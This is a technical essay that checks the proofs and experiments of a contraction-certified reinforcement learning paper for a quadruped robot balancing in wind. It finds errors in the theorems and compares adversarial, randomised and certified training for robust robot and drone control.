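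The error appears in an early draft, which one of the three joint first authors keeps online, and in the version of March 2026. The later version adds remarks about the certified region and approximation errors but leaves the sign unchanged. The Caltech laboratory where the work took place lists the article in its publication list, *Journal Papers*, as due to appear in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2026, and mentions no correction there.

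### The policy, the metric and the loss

The robot is a Unitree Go1 with twelve joints. Its policy reads the joint angles q and chooses a target angle q_d for each joint, which is a planned pose plus a learned correction. Two hundred times a second, a simple controller turns the targets into motor torques:

u = 30(q_d − q) + 0.8(q̇_d − q̇).

A second network computes the metric. It receives the joint angles and speeds, plus the position and velocity of the robot's centre of mass, which only the simulator provides. It outputs a matrix Θ, and the metric is M = ΘᵀΘ, which cannot have negative eigenvalues. A penalty keeps the eigenvalues of M between m̲ and m̄.

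For each sample, Zinage and colleagues take the error e = x − x_d, where x_d contains the joint targets and the desired position and velocity of the body. The squared distance is V = eᵀM(x)e, and the contraction penalty can be written as

max(0, V̇/V + α + ε), with V̇ = eᵀ(Ṁ + AᵀM + MA)e.

The penalty is zero if V falls at a relative rate of at least α + ε, where α is the rate the designer wants to prove and ε is a margin for approximation errors. With α = 1 and ε = 0.1, a sample where V falls at a relative rate of 1.2 has no penalty, and one where it falls at 0.5 has a penalty of 0.6. Because α is the rate for squared distance, the contraction rate λ used so far equals α/2.

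Training adds this penalty, multiplied by 0.01, to the ordinary loss of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm. It also rescales both networks' weights to limit how steeply their outputs can change with their inputs. With 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel, training took about two hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card, which is little computation for a robot of this size.

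Dividing by V is a good choice because it stops the network from reducing the penalty just by shrinking M. But at each state the penalty tests the contraction inequality only in the direction of e, and the inequality must hold in every direction. Zinage and colleagues write that minimising the loss with a suitable ε guarantees the inequality throughout the region, but their condition on ε does not involve the distance between samples, so it cannot rule out violations between them. Cho and colleagues also object that the paper does not show that training with this penalty produces a contracting policy.

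Theorem 1 is supposed to supply the missing guarantee.

### The sign error in Theorem 1

Let r(x) be the largest eigenvalue of the residual

M^(−1/2)(Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + αM)M^(−1/2).

The closed loop contracts at the desired rate if r(x) ≤ 0 at every state in the region. In slightly simplified notation, the theorem claims that

r(x) ≤ C_f + C_B + C_J·L_π·J̄ + (L_M/√m̲)(f̄ + B̄ū) − α,

and that the closed loop is contracting if the right-hand side is negative.

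The first term, C_f, bounds the effect of the motion that occurs regardless of the commands. The second, C_B, covers how much the strength of a command's effect varies between states. The third bounds the effect of feedback, where L_π is the steepest slope of the policy and J̄ is the steepest slope of the sensor readings. The fourth bounds how fast the metric changes along the motion, where L_M limits the metric's slope and f̄ + B̄ū limits the speed of the state.

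The last term should be +α, because the residual contains +αM, and multiplying αM by M^(−1/2) on both sides gives α times the identity. Zinage and colleagues correctly write this term as +αI midway through the proof, when they split the residual into parts, but two steps later they write it as −α.

Two systems with one state variable and no controller show the consequences. With M = 1, the only terms left are C_f and α.

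| System | Desired α | True residual | Printed bound | Bound with +α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ẋ = x (unstable) | 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| ẋ = −x (stable) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The printed test certifies the system that diverges and fails to certify the one that converges. It can certify any system, because a corollary restates the condition as requiring α to exceed the sum of the other terms, and α is the convergence rate the designer asks for. Raising α can satisfy the test without making the robot converge faster.

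A reader can also spot the problem without following the algebra. The proof's final inequality has a matrix norm on the left and the sum with −α on the right. A norm is never negative, so if the inequality were correct, the right side could never be negative either. The theorem requires it to be negative, so it would never apply.

### Why correcting the sign is not enough

With +α, the bound is valid. But α is positive and every term on the right-hand side is zero or positive, so the bound is never negative and cannot certify any robot, however stable.

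This is because the proof bounds the size of each part of the residual and discards its sign. The constant C_f is 2 for both ẋ = x and ẋ = −x, although errors double in the first system in the time they take to halve in the second.

The same problem arises with feedback. Suppose the robot that tends to fall over, ẋ = x + u, uses the policy u = −3x, with M = 1. The uncontrolled motion contributes 2 to the residual and the feedback contributes −6, so the residual is α − 4, and the robot contracts for any α up to 4. But the theorem uses only the steepness of the policy, L_π = 3, which is the same for u = 3x, a policy that pushes the robot over. The corrected bound is 2 + 6 + α, the exact residual for u = 3x, because a proof that starts from L_π alone cannot rule that policy out.

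In the theorem, therefore, feedback can only reduce the stability margin. Zinage and colleagues conclude that tighter limits on the networks' slopes improve that margin. But the tightest limit, L_π = 0, gives a policy that ignores its sensors, and a robot doing a handstand under that policy would soon fall over.

Other errors are easier to repair. The theorem divides L_M by √m̲, but the proof divides it by m̲, which gives a larger term whenever m̲ is below 1. The constant C_J contains the product M^(1/2)BM^(−1/2), which is defined only if the robot has as many motors as state variables. The lemma that sets the margin ε relies on the same bound as Theorem 1, so it has no valid proof either.

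The theorem is also titled "Sim-to-Real Generalization Guarantee", and Zinage and colleagues say that it extends stability from the simulator to the real robot despite modelling errors. But no term in the theorem measures the difference between the simulator and the robot, so an engineer would still have to bound that difference separately.

To establish contraction, a method has to keep the signs, which means bounding the largest eigenvalue of the whole residual. Harapanahalli and colleagues do this with interval bounds, but for a system with ten state variables, while this robot has 36.

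### The factor of two in Theorem 2

Theorem 2 adds the disturbance. It does not depend on Theorem 1, because it simply assumes that the contraction inequality holds. For disturbances of size at most d̄, and with χ = m̄/m̲, the printed bound is

‖e(t)‖ ≤ (V(0)/√m̲)e^(−αt) + √χ·(d̄/α)(1 − e^(−αt)).

The rates here are twice what they should be. If V̇ ≤ −αV, the distance √V falls only half as fast as V in relative terms:

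d√V/dt = V̇/(2√V) ≤ −(α/2)√V.

A disturbance adds at most √m̄·d̄ to this rate. Solving for √V as before and dividing by √m̲ gives

‖e(t)‖ ≤ √(V(0)/m̲)·e^(−αt/2) + 2√χ·(d̄/α)(1 − e^(−αt/2)).

The final error is therefore at most 2√χ·d̄/α, twice the printed value. The system ẋ = −x + d confirms this. With M = 1, V = x² falls at a relative rate of 2 when d = 0, so α = 2 and the printed formula gives a bound of d̄/2. But a constant disturbance d = d̄ holds the state at x = d̄, an error equal to the corrected bound.

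The mistake probably comes from a change of convention. Zinage and colleagues refer to the tutorial by Tsukamoto and colleagues for the proof, and that tutorial defines α by V̇ ≤ −2αV, which makes α the decay rate of the distance itself. Copying a formula from one convention to the other without changing α halves the tube. The first term has a related error, as it uses the squared distance V(0) instead of the distance √V(0). This understates the starting error whenever V(0) is below 1.

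With these corrections, Theorem 2 is the general error bound √(m̄/m̲)·d̄/λ with λ = α/2. It holds for any closed loop, including this robot's, if someone proves contraction by another method and the remaining assumptions are true.

### Four assumptions that a legged robot strains

**Smooth motion.** Zinage and colleagues assume that f and B have continuous derivatives, and Tsukamoto and colleagues also build their theory for smooth systems, but a foot stops abruptly when it strikes the ground. Suppose two copies of a robot each lower a foot at 1 m/s, with one foot a millimetre higher than the other. The lower foot lands first, and for the next thousandth of a second the speeds of the two feet differ by 1 m/s. If the feet started closer together, the difference in speed would be just as large but would last for less time. The distance between the two copies therefore cannot shrink steadily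 through the landing under any metric with fixed limits m̲ and m̄.

A certificate could conceivably cover only the case where the feet stay planted, because the motion can then be smooth. It would have to include a proof that the wind never makes the robot step or slip. An engineer could instead model the ground as slightly soft, but then the forces change very steeply with position, which makes any check over boxes or grids harder.

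The metric's 30 listed inputs are the joint angles, the joint speeds, and the position and velocity of the centre of mass. They leave out the body's orientation and rate of turn, which the other variables don't determine. For example, a robot balancing on two small feet can tip about the line between them without moving a joint. If the state x lacks orientation and rate of turn, ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u does not describe the motion, because two robots with the same x can move differently.

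**The policy must sense position.** The theorem claims that the error e, which includes the robot's position, shrinks. But the policy reads joint angles. Elsewhere, Zinage and colleagues mention contact and inertial sensors as possible inputs, and the real policy probably had some measure of tilt. None of these readings depends on where the robot stands on a level floor, so by the symmetry argument its position errors cannot contract. Cameras tracked the robot's position in the experiments, but the paper describes them only as recording it, not as supplying it to the policy.

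The robot could still stay in place without sensing its position, because its feet would not drift unless they stepped or slipped, and the training reward favoured staying near the start. A certificate could therefore leave out position and cover only posture and velocity.

**A target that the robot can follow.** The error bound requires x_d to be a motion that the robot would perform in calm air, but the joint targets do not form one. At rest, the controller produces torque only when a joint is away from its target, so a joint that carries weight in a handstand settles away from its target. If the gain of 30 is in newton-metres per radian, a joint carrying 6 newton-metres settles 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, away. The engineer should compare the robot with the motion it actually performs in calm air, or add this mismatch to d̄.

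The proof assumes that the robot never leaves a certain region. The 0.8-metre circle in the tests cannot serve as that region because it limits only the robot's position, not its tilt or speed.

### The numbers needed to compare the tube with the circle

In the handstand tests, the robot had to stay within 0.8 m of its starting point. To predict from the corrected bound whether it would, an engineer needs α, χ and d̄. Zinage and colleagues give wind speeds but none of these values, so nobody can calculate the width of their tube.

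To estimate the required values roughly, assume that the robot weighs 12 kg, presents an area of 0.15 m² to the wind and has a drag coefficient of 1. At ordinary air density, the drag force in newtons is then about 0.09 times the square of the wind speed in metres per second. For a robot that starts on target, the corrected bound stays within 0.8 m at all times if α is at least 2.5√χ·d̄.

| Wind speed | d̄ | Smallest α, χ = 1 | Smallest α, χ = 10 | Smallest α, χ = 100 |
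|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 m/s | 0.17 m/s² | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 6.4 m/s | 0.31 m/s² | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 8.0 m/s | 0.48 m/s² | 1.2 | 3.8 | 12 |
| 9.6 m/s | 0.69 m/s² | 1.7 | 5.5 | 17 |

These values of d̄ include only the push on the body as a whole. The wind also turns the body and loads the joints, so the true requirements are higher.

The last column uses the ratio Sun and colleagues allowed for their metrics. At 9.6 m/s, the distance in the metric would have to halve every 0.08 seconds, which is very fast for a robot balancing on two legs. Sharma and colleagues could not train controllers above a rate of 2 on their simulated systems. They also state the rate for squared distance. At that rate, χ would have to be below about 1.3 in the strongest wind, which means an almost perfectly round metric.

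The robot could stay inside the circle even if the tube were wider than the circle, because the general formula can overestimate how far a robot moves. For the racing drone, its bound on position was about 21 times too large. But a formula this loose may not explain why the robot stayed within 0.8 m, even if every error in the proof were repaired. A useful certificate would probably need a bound that accounts for the direction of the push.

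### The moving platform

The largest experiment used a platform that tilts and moves under the robot. Zinage and colleagues ran 2,500 episodes, presumably in simulation, with 500 at each of five settings. The settings differ in how many control points define the platform's path. The platform moves faster with more points and stays at steep angles longer with fewer.

The paper compares ContractionPPO with ordinary PPO, RMA and TumblerNet. RMA, or rapid motor adaptation, estimates hidden conditions such as terrain and payload while the robot moves. TumblerNet makes four-legged robots walk on two legs. The comparison also includes a fixed-metric version of ContractionPPO, with M = I, which measures ordinary distance. The results in the paper's table differ from those in its text.

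| Method | Failure rate in their table | Failure rate in their text |
|---|---|---|
| ContractionPPO | 0.00 | 10% |
| RMA | 0.20 | 38% |
| PPO | 0.99 | 89% |
| TumblerNet | 1.00 | 100% |
| Fixed metric, M = I | 1.00 | no figure |

Rounding cannot explain this, because a rate of 10% means 250 failures and a rate that rounds to 0.00 means at most 12. The text also describes failures of ContractionPPO that gradually increase with the number of control points, but the table has 0.00 at every setting. The results in the text are not all worse than those in the table, since PPO does better in the text. The text and table may come from different rounds of experiments. The early draft contains the same mismatch, and the project page by Zinage and colleagues repeats the figures in the table.

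If the table is right and the count is exactly zero, the 3/N rule puts the failure rate below about 0.12%, with 95% confidence, for platform motions like those tested. If the text is right, the robot fails one time in ten. Either way, ContractionPPO did far better than the alternatives. Zinage and colleagues report that on the real platform, it also stayed inside the circle while all three other methods left it.

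The comparison with ordinary PPO is the most informative because, according to the project page by Zinage and colleagues, all the baselines used the same reward for staying near the start. The gap between 0.99 and 0.00 is strong evidence that something in the new training method helps, but it may not be the metric alone. ContractionPPO also limits the slope of the policy network, which can by itself make a policy's actions change less abruptly, and Zinage and colleagues do not say in the paper whether the PPO baseline had the same limit. Training PPO with that limit but without the contraction penalty would separate the two effects.

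The fixed metric is a weaker comparison than it appears, because no policy can satisfy its inequality and the designer was penalising the robot for a violation it could not avoid. Position changes at a rate equal to velocity, which does not depend on position. An error e purely in position therefore satisfies eᵀ(A + Aᵀ)e = 0, and the residual in that direction is α, which is positive. The 100% failure rate shows that the choice of metric matters, but a constant metric that mixes position with velocity, like the one for the racing drone, would have been a fairer comparison.

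### The wind tunnel

For the wind tests, Zinage and colleagues repeated the handstand on the real robot at wind speeds of 4.8, 6.4, 8.0 and 9.6 m/s. The robot stayed within the 0.8-metre circle at all four speeds. It moved further from its starting position in stronger wind and then settled again. This is consistent with contraction, but many controllers that are merely stable near their target would behave the same way.

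They plot the robot's paths but do not report the number of runs, how long each lasted, or the largest distance at each speed. If they made one run per speed, the four successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53% at the 95% confidence level. They also did not measure the force on the robot, and that measurement would have given a value for d̄.

Zinage and colleagues describe wind tests only for ContractionPPO, and the wind videos on their project page show no other method. Ordinary PPO might have fallen at 4.8 m/s or stood at 9.6 m/s. Its failures on the tilting platform make a fall at 4.8 m/s more plausible, but a robot can handle a tilting floor badly and a steady wind well. So the tests are evidence that this robot can hold a handstand in a 9.6 m/s wind, but not that the contraction penalty is the reason.

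It is also unclear whether training was free of disturbances, since the paper says in one place that there were no external disturbances and in another only that there were no strong ones. Harutyunyan, one of the joint first authors, describes building a simulation of the Go1 on a moving platform for "ship-like dynamics training". If the policy trained on that platform, its training was not nominal, because a moving floor is a disturbance. The 2,500 platform episodes would then have tested a kind of disturbance the policy had already met in training, and only the wind would have been new.

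A more decisive experiment would test the PPO and RMA policies in the same tunnel, raising the wind in small steps until each robot falls and repeating this several times per policy. Measuring the force on the robot at each step would show how large a d̄ each policy withstands, whether or not it has a certificate.

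## Adversarial and randomised training compared with nominal training

Zinage and colleagues report wind-tunnel tests only for their own method, so any comparison with training against disturbances has to come from other experiments, most of them in simulation. Two common alternatives to nominal training are adversarial training, in which an opponent chooses the disturbances that do the most harm, and domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws disturbances, or physical parameters such as mass, at random.

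### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training looks for a policy π that solves

max over π of min over μ of E[Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, uₜ)], with uₜ = π(xₜ), dₜ = μ(xₜ) and ‖dₜ‖ ≤ d̄.

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over runs. The opponent μ, usually a second neural network, maps the state to a force within the limit. Domain randomisation replaces the minimum over μ with an average over a distribution the designer picks.

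Adversarial training comes from H∞ control, a branch of control theory that limits the worst-case ratio of error to disturbance. According to *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019), Morimoto and Doya brought the idea into reinforcement learning in 2005 by modelling uncertainty as an opponent of the controller. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained the opponent by reinforcement learning too. They treated errors in the simulator as extra forces, so a policy trained against the opponent's pushes should also cope with a robot that differs from its model. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, describe the resulting policies as robust in tests but without theoretical guarantees.

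Adversarial training usually alternates, with one player learning while the other stays fixed. Nakanishi and colleagues note that this doubles the number of simulated steps. Training can also fail, even for linear systems. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) cites a 2020 paper by Zhang, Hu and Başar on the stability and convergence of adversarial training for such systems.

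Take ẋ = u + w, where w is the opponent's force, and let the policy be u = −kx. The policy pays a cost of x² + 0.25u² per second. The opponent receives that cost but pays a charge of 0.36w², which takes the place of a hard limit on its force. Without an opponent, the best gain is k = 2. Suppose training starts from this policy and the opponent learns a rule w = ℓx. From a start at x₀, its total score is

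(2 − 0.36ℓ²)x₀² / (2(2 − ℓ)).

The score rises with ℓ and goes to infinity as ℓ approaches 2, where the push cancels the feedback and the robot no longer returns to its target. An opponent that follows its gradient therefore eventually destabilises a policy that was optimal in calm conditions, and the policy's next update starts from a loop with infinite cost. The opponent's best score is finite only if k exceeds about 3.02. Alternating training can then settle at k = 3.62, but the designer has to start with a fairly robust policy.

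A hard limit on the force would prevent the infinite score here, but not for a robot that a strong enough push can topple. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, point out that an opponent can learn faster than the controller and overwhelm it with large forces. They therefore have the opponent maximise the accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared force. In a linear system that starts at rest, doubling the force quadruples both quantities, so the ratio stays the same. A larger force raises the ratio only where the cost grows faster than the square of the force, for example where a pendulum starts to fall.

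Taken literally, the ratio also rewards an opponent that barely pushes, because as the force shrinks, the denominator goes to zero while a small starting error keeps the numerator above zero. Lee and Lee effectively remove this incentive by adding a constant of 1 to each normalising term.

### Tests inside and outside the trained range

Lee and Lee tried their method on two simulated pendulums that balance on a moving cart. They trained 20 policies with each method and tested them under a constant sideways force, with no opponent present.

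On a two-link pendulum, the opponent could push with a force of up to 5 during training. In tests at a force of 4, the new method's policies fell in 8% of runs, while the five main alternatives' policies fell in 54 to 100%. At a force of 6, just outside the trained range, the new method's policies fell in 78% of runs and the alternatives' in 87 to 100%. The advantage had almost disappeared, and an engineer could not have predicted from the training where this would happen.

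Even in runs without a force, nominal training led to about 30 times the cost of the new method, probably because every run started within 0.01 of the upright position and the policy had little practice in recovering from large errors. Training with random pushes also lowered the cost of runs without a force. Part of the benefit of training with disturbances may therefore come from the states they lead to rather than from the forces themselves. A designer can reach those states in simulation without disturbances by starting the runs further from the target. The certificate methods of Sun and colleagues go further by sampling the whole region.

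The results were quite different on the single pendulum, which is an easier task. The opponents could push with up to 2.5 during training. The table gives average costs, so lower is better.

| Training | No force | Force of 6 | Worst change of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Opponent, method of Pinto and colleagues | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
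| Opponent, ratio method | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Nominal training performed almost as well as the best adversarial method under the largest force. Training with random masses protected best against a changed mass but worst against a force, where its cost was nearly twice that of nominal training. So randomising one property of the simulator does not necessarily prepare a policy for a different disturbance, and can make it perform worse.

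All these figures are for constant pushes. Lee and Lee say their objective gives no formal guarantee, because it measures the cost against one opponent rather than every possible disturbance.

### The worst attack and the proved bound

An attack yields a lower limit on the worst case, since some permitted disturbance certainly causes at least that much error. A certificate yields an upper limit. The true worst case lies between them:

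worst error found ≤ true worst error ≤ certified error.

Suppose an engineer searches for the worst wind for the racing drone's loop, ë = −4e − 4ė + d, where the disturbance d is at most 0.5 m/s², but considers only winds that vary as sin t. The strongest of these moves the drone by 0.5/(4 + 1) = 0.10 m. The ellipse certificate gave 0.136 m. The engineer can conclude that the worst-case displacement lies between 0.10 and 0.136 m without knowing its exact value, 0.125 m. A wide gap between the two figures would mean that the search is weak, the certificate is loose, or both.

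*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes adversarial training as minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss. That bound can fall because the policy has become more robust or because attacks have become harder to find, so a low value shows only that the search found nothing worse. Certified training minimises an upper bound, which can fall because the policy has become more robust or because it has become easier to analyse. In either case, the true worst-case loss is guaranteed to be no higher than the final bound, even if that bound is disappointing.

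### What an opponent can teach

Adversarial training requires only a simulator that can apply forces, not a metric, a verifier or equations of motion. It therefore works for robots that have dozens of joints and whose feet strike the ground, for which the proofs in this field are hard to apply.

Training with disturbances also rewards behaviour that nominal training does not. A walking robot might learn to crouch or spread its feet because an opponent keeps pushing it, while without disturbances that stance only wastes energy. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The short bridge is better in clear conditions, but the long one may be better in fog, and training only in clear conditions gives a policy no incentive to use it.

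The same effect appears in the game with one state variable. For each of three settings, the table shows the best policy, its final error under a steady push of d̄, and its cost in calm runs relative to the lowest possible.

| Opponent's charge | Gain k | Final error | Calm cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 2 | 0.50d̄ | 1 |
| 0.36w² | 3.6 | 0.28d̄ | 1.18 |
| 0.26w² | 10.2 | 0.10d̄ | 2.65 |

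Training against the moderate opponent lowers the policy's performance in calm conditions by 18% and makes the tube little more than half as wide. That tradeoff looks worthwhile, but nominal training with this cost function would never produce it.

However, the designer could reach the same gain without an opponent by reducing the weight on effort from 0.25 to 0.076. The formula √(m̄/m̲)·d̄/λ shows how much more gain is needed. The case for adversarial training is strongest for a robot whose best response to wind is a different posture or gait, because there may be no such simple adjustment.

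### Overcaution and a bound chosen in advance

Training against the lightly penalised opponent in the last row of the table raises the gain to 10.2 and multiplies the loss when running without disturbances by 2.65. As the opponent's penalty falls towards 0.25w², the gain grows without limit. A high gain also makes the controller less tolerant of sensor delay, which an opponent that only applies forces does not test.

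*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which planning against a strong opponent produces a policy that gives up the task. The task is to reach a goal in one corner of a small grid, where some squares end the run with a penalty. The opponent can alter where each move leads, and the resulting policy stays away from the route to the goal. The paper's solution is to weaken the attack wherever it would do too much damage. At each state, it must still be possible to earn the worst return plus a fraction α of the difference between the worst and undisturbed returns. If the undisturbed return is 100, the worst is 20 and α is 0.6, a suitable policy must still be able to earn 68.

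Schott and colleagues tested their method on a simulated running robot, attacking its sensor readings instead of its body. Policies trained at one attack strength did well at that strength but much worse at far weaker or stronger ones. Training with randomly drawn strengths protected against a wider range of attacks, and their method with α = 0.6 did better still, both with and without attacks. These results come from one robot and three training runs per setting. The study leaves attacks on the robot's motion to future work, so it gives only indirect evidence about wind.

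Adversarial and randomised training require the engineer to set the disturbance strength before training, whereas a certificate lets the engineer choose the bound d̄ afterwards, even on the day of the flight. Suppose a racing drone's route leads through a gap that leaves 0.2 m on either side. In an 8 m/s wind, the exact tube is 0.125 m wide and the planner can use the gap. In a 16 m/s wind, with linear drag, the tube is 0.25 m wide and the planner has to go around. The policy is the same in both cases. A policy that is trained against 16 m/s winds and chooses its own route without measuring the wind may take the detour on calm days too.

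This advantage comes from the certificate, not from nominal training itself. An engineer can also prove a contraction rate for an adversarially trained policy if its closed loop satisfies the inequality. Nominal training alone does not protect a policy against wind or quantify how well it withstands wind.

### Five training winds and two drones

Huang's simulations compare nominal training with training in wind. Huang used five conditions: no wind, single 1-cosine gusts, von Kármán turbulence, the same turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts, and airflow from a large-eddy simulation, which computes the larger eddies near the ground from the equations of fluid motion. The simulator drew a new wind for every training run, so the four windy conditions are forms of domain randomisation. Huang trained five policies in each condition and flew each policy in all five conditions. The policies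 received no wind measurements.

The table gives the percentage of the racing drone's flights that ended in a crash. Each entry is based on 50 flights, and the mean wind speed in the windy tests was 8 m/s. The last two rows are for classical controllers, which need no training.

| Training | No wind | Gusts | Turbulence | Vortices | Large-eddy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wind | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
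| Gusts | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Turbulence | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Vortices | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large-eddy | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric controller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PID controller | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Training in a particular wind gave no clear advantage in that wind. Policies trained in turbulence crashed in 8% of turbulent flights, the same rate as policies trained without wind. Average position errors were also similar, between 0.29 and 0.33 m for every combination of training and test conditions.

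Gust training looks better than nominal training in every column, but the differences are small. At a crash rate of 10%, the standard error of each entry is about 4 percentage points. The columns are also not independent, because each row's five policies flew in all of them. A single policy that crashed in half its flights would give its row a crash rate of 10% even if the other four never crashed. Huang also ranks gust training first in every test, but in three of the five columns the vortex-trained policies never crashed, while the gust-trained ones crashed in 2% of flights.

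On the 27 g drone, the order was nearly the reverse. In turbulence with a mean wind of 8 m/s, crash rates ranged from 36% after nominal training, which had no wind, to 58% after training with vortices. Huang says that gust training ranked best on this drone too, but nominal training had the lowest crash rate. If each rate again comes from 50 flights, the 22-point difference is a little over twice its standard error. This suggests a real difference, though comparing the highest and lowest of five rates exaggerates it.

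It is unclear why training in wind might have hurt the small drone. An 8 m/s wind is close to the drone's top speed, so strong winds may have ended many training flights before the policy could learn much from them. This would be the same problem as training against an opponent that is too strong.

The geometric controller, a classical design that computes tilt errors directly from the drone's orientation, outperformed every policy that had trained in wind. It was designed from a model without disturbances and has a stability proof for calm conditions, and Huang tuned it in calm air on the racing drone itself. It never crashed, and after the initial climb it stayed within centimetres of its target, compared with errors of about 0.1 m for a gust-trained policy.

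The PID controller also had no crashes in calm air, and its position error of 0.31 m was typical of the learned policies. But its settings came from the 27 g drone, and more than half its flights crashed in a mean wind of only 2 m/s. By Huang's drag estimate, that wind changes the racing drone's acceleration by about 0.13 m/s².

### Policies that estimate the wind

Tang and colleagues also trained policies with and without wind, for drones that fly between obstacles. During training, the drones reached their goals much less often in wind, but each policy flew in its own conditions. Tang and colleagues report no test of the calm-trained policy in wind, so their results show that navigating in wind is harder, but not that training in wind is necessary.

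Their other comparisons vary the information given to the policy. A small network estimates the disturbance from the last ten sets of readings, which cover a third of a second of flight. One version of the controller only subtracts this estimate from the commanded acceleration. The full version also gives the estimate to the policy, which can use it to choose a route. Giving the policy the estimate raised the success rate by an average of 8.3 percentage points over 12 simulated wind conditions.

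An experiment with a fixed set of obstacles shows that the improvement came from adapting the route to the wind. In a 7.5 m/s crosswind from one side, the simpler version reached the goal in 60% of 20 flights, and with the wind reversed it collided every time. The full version succeeded in all 40 flights. When the wind changed direction, it moved to the other side of the central obstacles, a behaviour that training in calm air would never reward.

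The reward that taught it this resembles a tube. It penalises the policy if the free space in the direction of the push is less than

0.5 m + 0.3 × (estimated disturbance in m/s²).

The exact tube for the racing drone's example loop has the same form, with a half-width of 0.25 m for every m/s² of disturbance. This figure follows from the closed loop, whereas Tang and colleagues chose their figure of 0.3. A planner could use a wind estimate to choose the route and a certified error bound to set the clearance.

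In the real flights among fans, the simpler version succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and the full version in 18. A gap of that size in either direction would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Two earlier navigation methods without wind estimates succeeded in 10 and 11 attempts.

### Searching for counterexamples to the certificate

An opponent can attack the certificate instead of the robot. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a controller together with a storage function V, which plays the part of a Lyapunov function. For every state x with V(x) ≤ ρ and every permitted disturbance d, the next state x⁺ has to satisfy two conditions:

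V(x⁺) ≤ ρ and V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ G²‖d‖² − ‖x‖².

The first condition keeps the robot inside the region. Summing the second over a whole run shows that the total squared error is at most V(x₀) plus G² times the total squared disturbance.

Training and checking proceed as follows.

1. Draw random states and disturbances, and penalise the networks wherever a condition fails.
2. From random starting points, follow gradients to the states and disturbances where the conditions fail worst. Store these counterexamples and penalise them as well.
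3. When the search has found nothing for several rounds, simulate runs from a larger box and extend the region to cover those that return to the target.
4. After training, let the verifier α,β-CROWN look for the largest ρ for which it can prove both conditions.

The opponent in step 2 needs only one time step, so it does not have to learn a long sequence of disturbances that gradually drives the robot to failure. If it misses a violation, step 4 still prevents a false certificate. Adversarial training speeds up the design here, but the guarantee comes from the verifier.

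Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor was barely strong enough to hold it horizontal, with a disturbance of up to a tenth of the motor's limit. They compared it with a standard method based on matrix inequalities, which replaces the sine in the pendulum's equation and the motor's limit with simpler bounds. The area refers to the certified region and is measured in angle times angular speed.

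| Method | Area | Relative to matrix inequalities | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities, initial controller | 0.16 | 1 | 2 seconds |
| Verifier, same controller and same V | 8.2 | 51 | 9 minutes |
| Verifier, trained V | 10.8 | 68 | 36 minutes |
| Verifier, trained V and controller | 12.5 | 78 | 32 minutes |

Most of the 78-fold improvement comes from changing the method of proof, since the first two rows use the same controller and function. Training adds a factor of 1.52. The original controller was already good, but the old certificate was far too conservative.

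The final result also has a lower limit of 12.5, the area for which the verifier proved the conditions, and an upper limit of 13.1, the largest area in which the gradient search found no counterexample. Unless the search missed one, the conditions hold up to 13.1, so a better verifier could certify about 5% more area.

The error bound is weak. With G = 100 and a constant disturbance at the limit of 0.075 newton-metres, it allows a root-mean-square error of 7.5, in mixed units of radians and radians per second. A circle of that radius has 14 times the area of the certified region, so the useful guarantee at the disturbance limit is that the pendulum never leaves the region. The error bound becomes informative for weaker disturbances.

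In a second experiment, the disturbance could be any force of up to 25% of the motor's force. This covers every motor with between 75% and 125% of the modelled strength, a tolerance that Doyle's controllers lacked. The method certified an area of 8.1, ten times the area certified using matrix inequalities, in just under two hours. The pendulum and its controller together have only four state variables, so we can infer little from these times about larger robots.

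### The comparison with image classifiers

Researchers test image classifiers with both attacks and verifiers, so the gap between the two results is easy to see. An attacker may change every pixel slightly, and the classifier should still give the right answer. Melis and colleagues first trained a network on attacked images. They then trained a second network, the student, to match the first network's answers even on attacked images while keeping a provable bound on its own worst-case error small. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, when each pixel may change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels.

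| Network | Unchanged images | Under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| Certified student | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |

The true figure is between 65.08% and 68.39% for the student, and could be as high as 72.41% for the adversarially trained network. The entry "about 0" means that the verifier ran out of time on each of the first ten images after 1,000 seconds, not that attacks exist for all of them. The adversarially trained network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can prove it. Making the student's robustness provable lowers its accuracy on unchanged images by more than nine points.

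Melis and colleagues use intervals for the provable part of the training, a simple method that takes the worst case of each term separately. Earlier work found that training with tighter bounds produces worse networks, apparently because they make the loss harder to minimise. A designer of robot certificates might therefore train with loose bounds and use tight ones only for the final check.

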